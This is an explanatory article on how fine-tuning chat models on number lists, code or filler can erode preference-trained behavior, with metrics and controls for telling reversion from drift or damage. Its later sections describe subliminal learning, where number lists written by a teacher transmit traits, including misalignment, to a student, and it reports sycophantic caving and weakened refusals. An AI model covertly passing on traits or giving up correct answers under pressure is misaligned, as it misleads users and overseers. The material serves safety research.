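# How fine-tuning on digits, code and other near-empty data weakens preference-trained behavior

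## What preference training changes, and what counts as empty data

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a chat model on its support tickets, or a programmer might fine-tune one on the code of a single library. The examples often contain nothing about what the model should refuse, how it should talk or what opinions it should state, but training on them can still change its behavior in those areas.

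Lists of numbers are the plainest case of near-empty data. For *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría trained chat models of four to eight billion parameters on sets of 10,000 short replies, each a list of up to ten integers between 0 and 999. They then asked the models to name a favorite animal, actor or politician. Before this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to name a politician in roughly 20 to 25% of its answers. It acquired that reluctance somewhere in its earlier training, and the number lists contain nothing that would teach the model to keep or lose it. One question is whether the reluctance survives training on the lists. If it weakens, another is whether the model goes back to how it behaved at some earlier stage or just becomes a slightly different model.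 Answering that requires knowing what the earlier stages were.

### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the sequence. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model and a chat model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.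 Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Three kinds of training usually separate those two behaviors. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two or more responses is better. Lambert credits it mostly with teaching style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down, and with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning often comes last, using tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. For Tülu 3, the three stages used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts, respectively.

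The Olmo 3 models can be used to check this division of labor, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the end of every stage and published benchmark scores for each. Two other groups measured different things on the same checkpoints. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning when it answered the same prompt sixteen times.

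| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | After SFT | After preference training (DPO) | After reinforcement learning | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Safety score | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 12% | 32% | stable | Blank and colleagues |
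| Diversity left, base model = 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |

Preference training doubled the chat score and more than doubled the rate of caving in, but left the safety score where it was. The safety score was already high after SFT, whose data included about 110,000 safety prompts, and in the 32-billion-parameter version it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference training. So this family does not fit the common picture in which preference training supplies the refusals. If later fine-tuning returned Olmo 3 to its SFT checkpoint, the model should chat worse, cave in less, and score about the same on safety. A large loss of refusals would suggest that the fine-tuning had done something other than undo preference training.

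The caving-in was an accident. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 preference pairs and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those showed a model caving in. They traced the effect to which models had written the responses. In half of the pairs, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small one wrote every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as prone to cave in. When they trained on those pairs with the labels swapped, the rate of caving in fell to 0.6%. The effect does not occur with every training recipe, since the official Tülu 3 8B checkpoints show a slight decrease in caving in at the same stage.

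Developers also train in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final alignment stage. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2 goes from SFT to training on checkable tasks, with no preference stage. Lambert describes how developers of some of the largest 2026 models, among them Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, train around ten specialist models and then distill them into one. Such a model has no single sequence of earlier checkpoints to return to. Even Olmo 3 Instruct began its SFT from the SFT checkpoint of a separate reasoning model. Anyone who says a model has returned to an earlier checkpoint therefore needs to specify which one.

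### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT on $m$ examples, where $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ the response that the model should reproduce, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before that one. The term $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the same loss with whole responses in place of tokens. The sum covers only the response, so a model trained on number lists learns to produce the numbers, not the request for them.

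Preference training in its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two parts. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model to earn high scores, minus a KL penalty: a cost, with weight $\beta$, for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The model that best solves the RLHF problem has the form

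$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The usual model of human choice makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs:

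$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs.

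The reference model is normally a copy of the SFT checkpoint, and its weights never change. At the first step the trained model is identical to it, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss on a pair falls below this only if the ratio for the preferred response becomes larger than the ratio for the rejected one. DPO therefore trains a difference from the SFT checkpoint. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller difference is enough to reach any given loss below $\log 2$.

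Fine-tuning a finished chat model on digits generally uses the SFT loss, which does not contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This loss neither penalizes nor rewards losing the behaviors that preference training added, so the formula alone does not predict that they will fade.

### Steps, learning rates and adapters

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The step then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the step for each weight, but $\eta$ still sets the overall size.) One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained models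 on number lists using 10,000 prompts in batches of 64, which took 157 steps per epoch and 471 steps over three epochs.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small addition to some of them. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

in which $B$ is a tall, thin matrix with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter 65,536. van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

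Learning rates differ greatly between training stages. *WildTrace* (2026) trained Olmo 3 models by several methods, using a rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO. The number-list studies above used $2 \times 10^{-4}$, two hundred times the DPO rate. These rates are not directly comparable, because the higher one applies to adapter weights, where a step of a given size moves the model less far, and in a different way, than the same step on the full weights. Still, a few hundred steps on digits may change the model more than slightly.

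### Kinds of near-empty data

Near-empty data contain little or nothing that bears on the behavior under study. They come in grades, and even the emptiest carry some information.

No model can learn to predict uniformly random digits from a random-number generator better than chance. Training on them does teach a format (integers, commas, no greeting), a typical length, and the habit of always complying, since every request in the set is fulfilled. It may also move a chat model's number choices closer to a base model's. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probabilities that 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions assign when asked for one random integer. All 15 became less uniform with tuning. On a scale from 0 (a perfectly even spread over the numbers 1 to 30) to a maximum of 0.967, gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned version practically always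 picks 17 when the start of its answer is fixed. Training on truly random digits should partly reverse this change, so a small movement toward the base model could come from the digits themselves. This is an inference, because Ansari tested single numbers and not lists.

Number lists written by a language model carry traces of that model. A typical request in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supplies three numbers and asks for exactly thirty more. The replies only look random. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, were especially common. Some numbers also have meanings, so *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) discarded any list containing 13, 666, 911 or any of ten other numbers. A model trained on such lists can even pick up the favorite animal of the model that wrote them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and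 Paulo (2026) reproduced 40 to 92% of this effect in a small model using only the frequencies of the numbers.

Random digits complicate this ranking because they have less content than lists sampled from the model being trained at its ordinary probabilities, yet they change the weights more. The model already gives each of its own lists the probability with which it appears, so the SFT gradient at the first step averages to zero, and only sampling noise and any filtering change the weights.

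Filler text is the next step up in content. One experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) used prompts made of 5 to 12 random English words, drawn from a pool of 50 nouns, with a request for a short response. The prompts are meaningless, but each response is prose written by a particular model, and it has a tone. One fixed sentence repeated thousands of times would carry less information, and a model trained on it would soon have nothing left to learn from it.

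Ordinary code has a purpose, and it includes comments, variable names and strings in plain language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) therefore needed a stricter filter for code than for numbers. It removed every sample with the word "cat" and then used a second model to look for subtler traces.

Formatted answers to routine tasks are the least empty of the near-empty kinds of data. Public instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly demonstrate an assistant's manner, usual answer length and readiness to help, and Qi and colleagues found that training on them can weaken refusals. These sets contain little about harmful requests, but calling them "empty" is a stretch because they teach a model a lot about how to answer.

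### The placebo fine-tune

Researchers mostly train on such data for the sake of comparison. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on harmful medical advice and its behavior changes. Some of the change may come from the advice, and some from the mere fact of several hundred more gradient steps. A placebo fine-tune matches the real one in steps, format and settings and leaves out the content under study. The total change then splits in two:

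$$\text{treated} - \text{original} = (\text{treated} - \text{placebo}) + (\text{placebo} - \text{original})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of training as such.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's behavior even without harmful data. A reasoning model fine-tuned on entirely harmful medical answers ran out of tokens before finishing on 40% of the test questions, while the unmodified model almost never did. A placebo fine-tune with no harmful answers ran out on 30%. The difference between the two fine-tunes was too small to count as an effect, so the increase can't be attributed to the harmful answers.

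Placebos take several forms. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) keeps the prompts and shuffles the answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the model trains on its own answers to the same questions and loses far less safety than it does when trained on the original answers. Tang and colleagues train their control models on numbers from a model without the trait, and define transfer as the treated model's score minus the control's. That subtraction is right for their question, but it removes the effect of near-empty training by itself. Readers interested in that effect often have to get it from the control runs of studies designed to measure something else.

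A dataset that works as a control for one question can be a poor control for another. Number lists are a fair control in a study of a model's favorite animals. They are less suitable in a study of refusals, because training on ten thousand requests that all get an obliging reply teaches the model to comply, even if the requests are dull.

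## How to tell a return to an earlier checkpoint from drift or damage

If a chat model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on lists of digits, it may have moved back toward an earlier checkpoint, such as the one saved before preference training (reversion). It may instead have shifted in a direction unrelated to its training history (drift), or become worse at producing sensible text in general, including refusals (damage).

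A return to an earlier checkpoint, drift and damage can all lower a model's safety score. A base model complies with more harmful requests than a chat model, so a return to the base model's behavior would lower the score. Random drift would usually lower it too, because a score near its maximum has more room to fall than to rise. A model damaged enough to lose track of what the user asked may also fail to refuse. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to measure more than one behavior and know how the model behaved at each earlier stage.

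### The reversion fraction

For a single behavior, three rates are enough to say how far a model has gone back:

$$R = \frac{b_{\text{pref}} - b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{pref}} - b_{\text{earlier}}}$$

Here $b_{\text{pref}}$ is how often the preference-trained model shows the behavior before the new fine-tuning, $b_{\text{new}}$ is how often it does so afterward, and $b_{\text{earlier}}$ is the rate at a named earlier checkpoint. An $R$ of 0 means no change, and an $R$ of 1 means the model is back at the earlier rate. An $R$ above 1 means it has gone past that rate, and a negative $R$ means it has moved away from it. If the preference-trained model and the earlier checkpoint have the same rate, $R$ is undefined, and if their rates are close, small errors change $R$ a lot.

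OLMo 2 7B's scores differ widely between checkpoints on a test of how often models misjudge what a user needs. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 requests for advice and support. They call the main failure goal displacement, in which the model offers comfort in place of help. For example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings needs to hear about filing for unemployment benefits, so a reply that only recommends taking time and leaning on friends would count as displaced. To score a reply, a rater ignores the purely supportive sentences and checks whether a useful answer remains. Two language models rated OLMo 2's replies. The overall rate was 35.2% for the base model, 24.8% after SFT and 9.6% after DPO.

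Suppose someone trains the DPO checkpoint on digits and the rate rises to 14.0%. This figure is invented, but the other two are measurements.

$$R = \frac{9.6 - 14.0}{9.6 - 24.8} = \frac{-4.4}{-15.2} \approx 0.29$$

On this measure, the model would have gone 29% of the way back to its SFT checkpoint, which would be weak evidence of partial reversion. The rise of 4.4 points is about 10 of the 230 scenarios. If we treat the two measurements as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3.0 points, so the rise could well be chance. The fraction also depends on the scale. The same three rates give 38% on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

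The overall rate also isn't enough to show which earlier checkpoint a model is returning to, because that requires behaviors on which the checkpoints differ. In 65 of the scenarios, the user is distressed and also faces a practical constraint. Displacement there was 52.3% in both the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and 13.8% after DPO, so a rise could be a move toward either earlier checkpoint. In another 35 scenarios, the user only wants sympathy, and the failure is the opposite one, unwanted advice. The base model failed on 91.4% of these and the SFT checkpoint on 31.4%. A model returning to the base model should therefore eventually fail on most of them, while one returning to the SFT checkpoint should not.

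### When a return would make the model safer

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured safety at each released stage of OLMo 3 7B. They gave every checkpoint 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public safety benchmarks, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers safe or unsafe. They also scored the SORRY-Bench answers with that benchmark's own judge, which uses a different standard for whether an answer fulfills a request.

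| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, unsafe answers | 39.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| AILuminate, unsafe answers | 35.4% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, requests fulfilled (own judge) | 55.4% | 14.2% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

SFT made the model much safer, and DPO undid a small part of that. The reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, shows the same rise at DPO, from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate. The developers' own safety score for the Instruct model hardly changed at that stage, so the loosening appears on some tests but not others.

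Suppose that digit training raises the final model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 3.9% to 8%. The 8% is invented.

$$R = \frac{3.9 - 8.0}{3.9 - 3.0} = \frac{-4.1}{0.9} \approx -4.6$$

The model has become less safe and moved away from its SFT checkpoint. The exact value of $-4.6$ is unreliable because the 0.9-point gap in the denominator is about four requests out of 436, which is less than the gap's standard error. But whatever the true gap is, the model's 8% unsafe rate is well above the SFT checkpoint's 3%. AILuminate allows a better comparison because its gap of 5.0 points is about 60 requests out of 1,200, or nearly five standard errors. A full return to SFT there would cut the unsafe rate from 9.8% to 4.8%.

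The same invented 8% gives a different $R$ for other checkpoints. $R$ is 0.12 against the base model, so a slight move toward it remains possible. Latif and colleagues prompted the base model with plain text and the later checkpoints with a chat format, so part of the gap between them may come from the format. $R$ is 2.9 against the DPO checkpoint, so the 8% is far past that checkpoint.

Sun, Conmy and Engels found similar evidence in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They followed OLMo 3 7B Instruct through its training and found that safety-related values grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Most of the change during DPO was a drop in the model's tendency to refuse.

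If preference training made a model refuse less, as it did with OLMo 3 Instruct, returning to the SFT checkpoint would make it refuse more. So if OLMo 3 Instruct complies with more harmful requests after training on digits, the loss of its preference training can't be the explanation. It might be moving toward the base model, it might have learned compliance from the digit data, or it might be damaged. In a model that learned most of its refusals from preference training, the same change could be a return to the SFT checkpoint. Many studies report only that a safety score fell, and if the model's earlier checkpoints are not public, readers can't tell which case applies.

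### Several behaviors at once

With several behaviors, the rates for each model form a vector, a list with one number per behavior. Let $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{earlier}} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pref}}$ be the whole path back to the earlier checkpoint and $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pref}}$ the change that the new fine-tuning actually made. The change then splits into a part along the line between the two checkpoints and a remainder $\mathbf{e}$ at right angles to it:

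$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = R\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}, \qquad R = \frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{d}}$$

With one behavior, this is the earlier formula and the remainder is zero. With more, $R$ is an average of the separate fractions, each weighted by the square of that behavior's gap between the checkpoints. Behaviors that preference training barely affected therefore have almost no influence on $R$, and any change in them goes into the remainder.

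The OLMo 3 example shows why this helps. Take as a second behavior how often the model gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer (12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, in Blank and colleagues' counts). Suppose that the digit-trained model with the 8% unsafe rate now gives in 27% of the time, another invented figure. Its separate fractions are 0.25 for giving in and $-4.6$ for unsafe answers, and their plain average of about $-2.2$ is useless. The projection gives

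$$R = \frac{(-5)(-20) + (4.1)(-0.9)}{20^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.24$$

The remainder is $-0.2$ points for giving in and $+4.3$ points for unsafe answers, and it makes up 45% of the squared length of the change. Nearly all of it comes from the rise in unsafe answers. So the model would have gone about a quarter of the way back on giving in, the behavior that preference training changed most, and would also have lost refusals in a way that reversion does not explain.

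These numbers depend on the units. A behavior that ranges over 40 points will outweigh one that ranges over 4, so researchers should normally divide each rate by its measurement error or by its spread across repeated runs before projecting. They also need to compare the results with what chance would produce. If drift is equally likely to go in any direction, then with $k$ behaviors an average of $1/k$ of its squared length will fall on the line. With 20 behaviors that is 5%. $R$ will also be positive half the time.

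Some behaviors shift together, so measuring many of them gives less independent evidence than it seems to. Using only the preference data, without training a model, Sun and colleagues predicted roughly how OLMo 3's values would shift (rank correlation 0.74), but they suspect their method mostly picked up the drop in refusals. A survey of many values may therefore be close to one measurement repeated many times. A test that covers opinions, answer length, tone, giving in to users, and refusals would be better than a long list of safety questions.

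### Controls

A sound test needs the actual earlier checkpoints, which the OLMo families provide. Every checkpoint should get the same questions, settings and judge. Open checkpoints also allow a more direct test, which is to train the SFT checkpoint on the same digits, since it has no preference training to lose. If the preference-trained model is returning to its earlier behavior, the two models should become more alike. If both instead become more compliant by the same amount, the change is probably a general push toward compliance rather than a return.

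Drift by definition has no consistent direction, so telling it apart from reversion requires comparing runs with several random seeds. If $R$ is positive in every run but the remainder points in a different direction each time, reversion is a reasonable interpretation. If the remainder is also the same each time, the model is learning something from the data.

Measurement also adds noise. Latif and colleagues evaluated one set of saved models twice with the same recorded settings, always taking the most probable next token. One fine-tuned model scored 3.0 points less safe than its starting point in one evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the other. A 4-point change on a single pass through a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model changed. For their main results, they switched to sampling eight answers per question.

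A study of near-empty data also needs its own control, such as training the model on its own ordinary answers for the same number of steps. Comparing that run with the digit run would show how much of the effect comes from the digits and their format, and how much comes simply from training for a few hundred steps.

Damage is easy to miss because a broken model can look safe. Safety judges usually count an answer as unsafe only if it gives real help with the harmful request, and a model that writes nonsense gives none. Latif and colleagues had a similar problem with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but the rate would have been 11.7% if the missing answers had been counted as safe. This matters especially for OLMo 3, because a return to SFT would also lower its unsafe rate. Researchers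 should report how many answers were complete and coherent, and should include harmless requests to catch a model that has started refusing everything.

Capability checks also need an earlier checkpoint for comparison. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 65.1 on mathematics problems after SFT and 87.3 at the end of training. If fine-tuning on digits lowered its score to 75, the model might be damaged or might be returning to its SFT behavior. A return to SFT could not explain a fall to 40, which is well below the SFT score.

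Rates near zero create a floor effect. Five of the 18 models in Ariel and Laban's main comparison showed no goal displacement in the 130 scenarios designed to provoke it. Fine-tuning cannot lower a rate of zero, and any rise would bring the model closer to an earlier checkpoint that had the problem, so even a random change would look like reversion. A fair test uses behaviors whose rates can rise or fall, or measures the probability that the model gives to a refusal, which can change before any answer does.

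Regression to the mean produces the same illusion. A researcher who looks for the behaviors that preference training changed most will tend to pick ones where $b_{\text{pref}}$ was extreme partly by chance. When those behaviors are measured again, the rate tends to move back toward the earlier checkpoint's, even without further training. In the OLMo 2 example, suppose that the DPO checkpoint's true rate is 11.6% and that the measured 9.6% was low by chance, an error of about one standard error. An unchanged model would then average 11.6% on fresh scenarios and get an $R$ of 0.13. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the behaviors with one set of questions and measuring all the models again with another.

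### A proposal for placebo-controlled explanations

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these controls should become standard when a developer explains why a new version of a model behaves differently. They list ten requirements, with audits and regulation in mind. Explanations should hold across seeds and rewordings of the questions, and a placebo fine-tune should show that the specific intervention, not generic training drift, caused the change.

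The paper contains two kinds of numbers. An opening example describes a medical model that recommends urgent care 85%, 90% and then 20% of the time across three versions. Those figures are only an illustration. The results of the main experiment come from real runs. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on bad medical advice and searched its answers to 93 urgent scenarios for phrases that recommend immediate care. The rate fell from 29.0% to 10.8%, and stayed between 8.6% and 10.8% across three seeds. (An earlier version of the paper reported 90% and 20% for the same pair of models on 15 prompts. A single yes-or-no count over 15 prompts cannot come to 90%, since 13 is 87% and 14 is 93%, so the newer figures are the ones to use.)

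The placebo model recommended urgent care in 36.6% of the scenarios, 7.6 points more than the original model. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have raised the rate, and the bad advice to have lowered it by 25.8 points from that higher level. But the placebo data were correct medical advice, which could itself teach a model to send people to a doctor. So although the placebo model is a good control for the harmful content, we can learn little from it about the effects of near-empty training.

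In a second experiment, which is a closer test, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical advice and, separately, on creative writing with the same adapter settings. The unrelated creative-writing training barely changed how often the model recommended urgent care, from 46.2% of the scenarios to 48.4%, while the bad-advice training reduced it to 2.2%.

The team then added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each scenario. The original model recommended urgent care significantly more often with the added words, and neither fine-tuned model did. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the lost sensitivity is not specific to the medical data, and that they would have blamed the bad advice if they had compared against the original model alone. They are right to be cautious about blaming the bad advice, but the evidence that creative writing removed the sensitivity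 is weak. The 95% interval for the effect of the added words runs from 2.2 to 17.2 points in the original model and from $-4.3$ to 12.9 in the creative-writing model. The intervals overlap so much that the creative-writing model may have kept much of its sensitivity.

Neither experiment tests for reversion, because neither includes a checkpoint from before the original model. The proposal compares a model before and after one intervention and uses the placebo to control for generic change. To study reversion, a team would instead try to explain that generic change and add the earlier checkpoint to the comparison. The base version of the Qwen model is public, so the extra measurement would take little work in that experiment.

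## What training on digits does

The most direct experiment would fine-tune a preference-trained model on digits and compare the result with the model's own SFT and base checkpoints. No published study seems to have done this. In some control runs, researchers trained chat models on number lists and tracked a few stated preferences. Other studies examine how number lists can pass traits from one model to another. Neither line of work measures a return to an earlier checkpoint, but they show that some kinds of digits change a model much more than others.

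### Neutral and random numbers

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, ran digit controls on five chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the neutral runs, each model continued a short list of random three-digit numbers with up to ten more, without any special instructions. A fresh copy of the model then trained on 7,500 of these lists for three epochs, or about 340 steps, using a rank-8 adapter and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

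To measure the effect, the team used 50 differently worded questions about the model's favorite animal. For each of 12 animals, they computed the exact probability that the answer would begin with that animal's name. Averaged over all 60 pairs of model and animal, the probability rose by 0.03 percentage points. The largest changes were around 0.7 points, such as the rise in Gemma's probability for ravens from 18.2% to 18.9%.

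The average change is weak evidence on its own, because a model that names one animal more often has to name something else less often, so the changes partly cancel. But the average absolute change in the published per-animal results is also small, at 0.14 points.

During training, the probabilities drifted slightly and irregularly. Some rose, others fell, and a few spiked and came back. Animals with a higher starting probability fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 60 pairs. Random noise would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that strong preferences are fragile. If training shifts an animal's log-odds by a small amount $s$, its probability $p$ changes by about $s\,p(1-p)$, which is far larger for an animal at 18% than for one at 0.1%. The fitted slope was 0.014, so an animal that starts at 20% would fluctuate by about 0.3 points more than one that starts near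 zero.

The same team also trained the models on what it calls purely random numbers, but didn't specify how it drew the numbers. Those runs had much larger effects. The averages in this table ignore whether each change was an increase or a decrease, and they come from the same published results.

| Model | Average change after its own lists (points) | Average change after random numbers (points) | Largest change after random numbers |
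|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.13 | 0.94 | elephant, 4.3% to 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.08 | 3.13 | dog, 19.9% to 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 2.56 | dog, 10.2% to 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 1.52 | raven, 18.2% to 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 0.51 | dragon, 12.2% to 10.0% |

Training on random numbers changed these preferences about twelve times as much as training on the models' own lists did, and it made the models' favorites less pronounced. Of the 21 pairs that started above 4%, 17 fell, and of the 39 that started below 4%, 32 rose.

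This could be a partial return to the base model, since later training narrows the range of a model's answers, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3. Alternatively, thousands of unpredictable numbers may teach a model to be less sure of any short answer. The format may matter too. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 12 animals' combined probability fell from 60% to 49%, so some of it went to other animals or to answers that open differently. Putting the same 50 questions to the base versions of these models, which are public, would help to separate the explanations.

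The random-number runs also cast doubt on the neutral lists as a placebo. In the study's main runs, the lists came from a copy of the model instructed to love a particular animal, and training on them was supposed to raise the preference for that animal. In eight of the 60 pairs, the preference instead fell by more than two points, and in six of those eight, random numbers lowered it too. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability for dogs fell by 8.4 points after training on lists from a dog-loving copy and by 8.1 points after training on random numbers. Part of what looks like a failed or reversed transfer may therefore be a general effect of training on numbers that the model would not have written itself. The neutral lists cannot control for this effect because the model wrote them.

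Neutral number lists from a different model can also have an effect. Tang and colleagues trained a small base model on lists from a related model with different initial weights, and neither model had a planted preference. The base model's probability of naming a dog fell from 0.82% to a median of 0.43% across 56 training settings. The median was 0.64% when the prompts that produced the lists contained 3 to 5 example numbers instead of the usual 10 to 20. The model and these probabilities are tiny, but the overall median was almost half the original probability, and nothing in the lists was about dogs.

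Training a chat model on another model's number lists reduces its mathematical ability much less than training it on the other model's chat answers. However, Tang and colleagues found that control students became worse at predicting ordinary text as the number of epochs grew, even though their training numbers came from their own untuned base model.

### Subliminal learning

Most of these controls exist because of a discovery that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A strict filter kept only outputs in the right format, such as "(285, 574, 384, ...)". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on these lists, and the student named owls as its favorite animal far more often than before. As a placebo, they trained another student on lists that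 the same model wrote without the owl instruction.

The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when students trained on code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned too, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student can also pick up more than a single word from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how a student of a cat-loving teacher might answer.

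Cloud and colleagues checked whether traces of owls had got past the filter. They asked language models to classify the lists, gave models the lists as examples to learn from, and read many of the lists themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

The lists did not work on every model, which is the best evidence against a hidden message that any reader could decode. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to other copies of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are different models but did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This matters for reversion because a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints also share earlier training, so digits from one might well affect the other.

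Later work weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting model, though the effect is usually slight when they don't. Tang and colleagues planted preferences in small base models and compared each student with control students. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain was 35.3 points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of the students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

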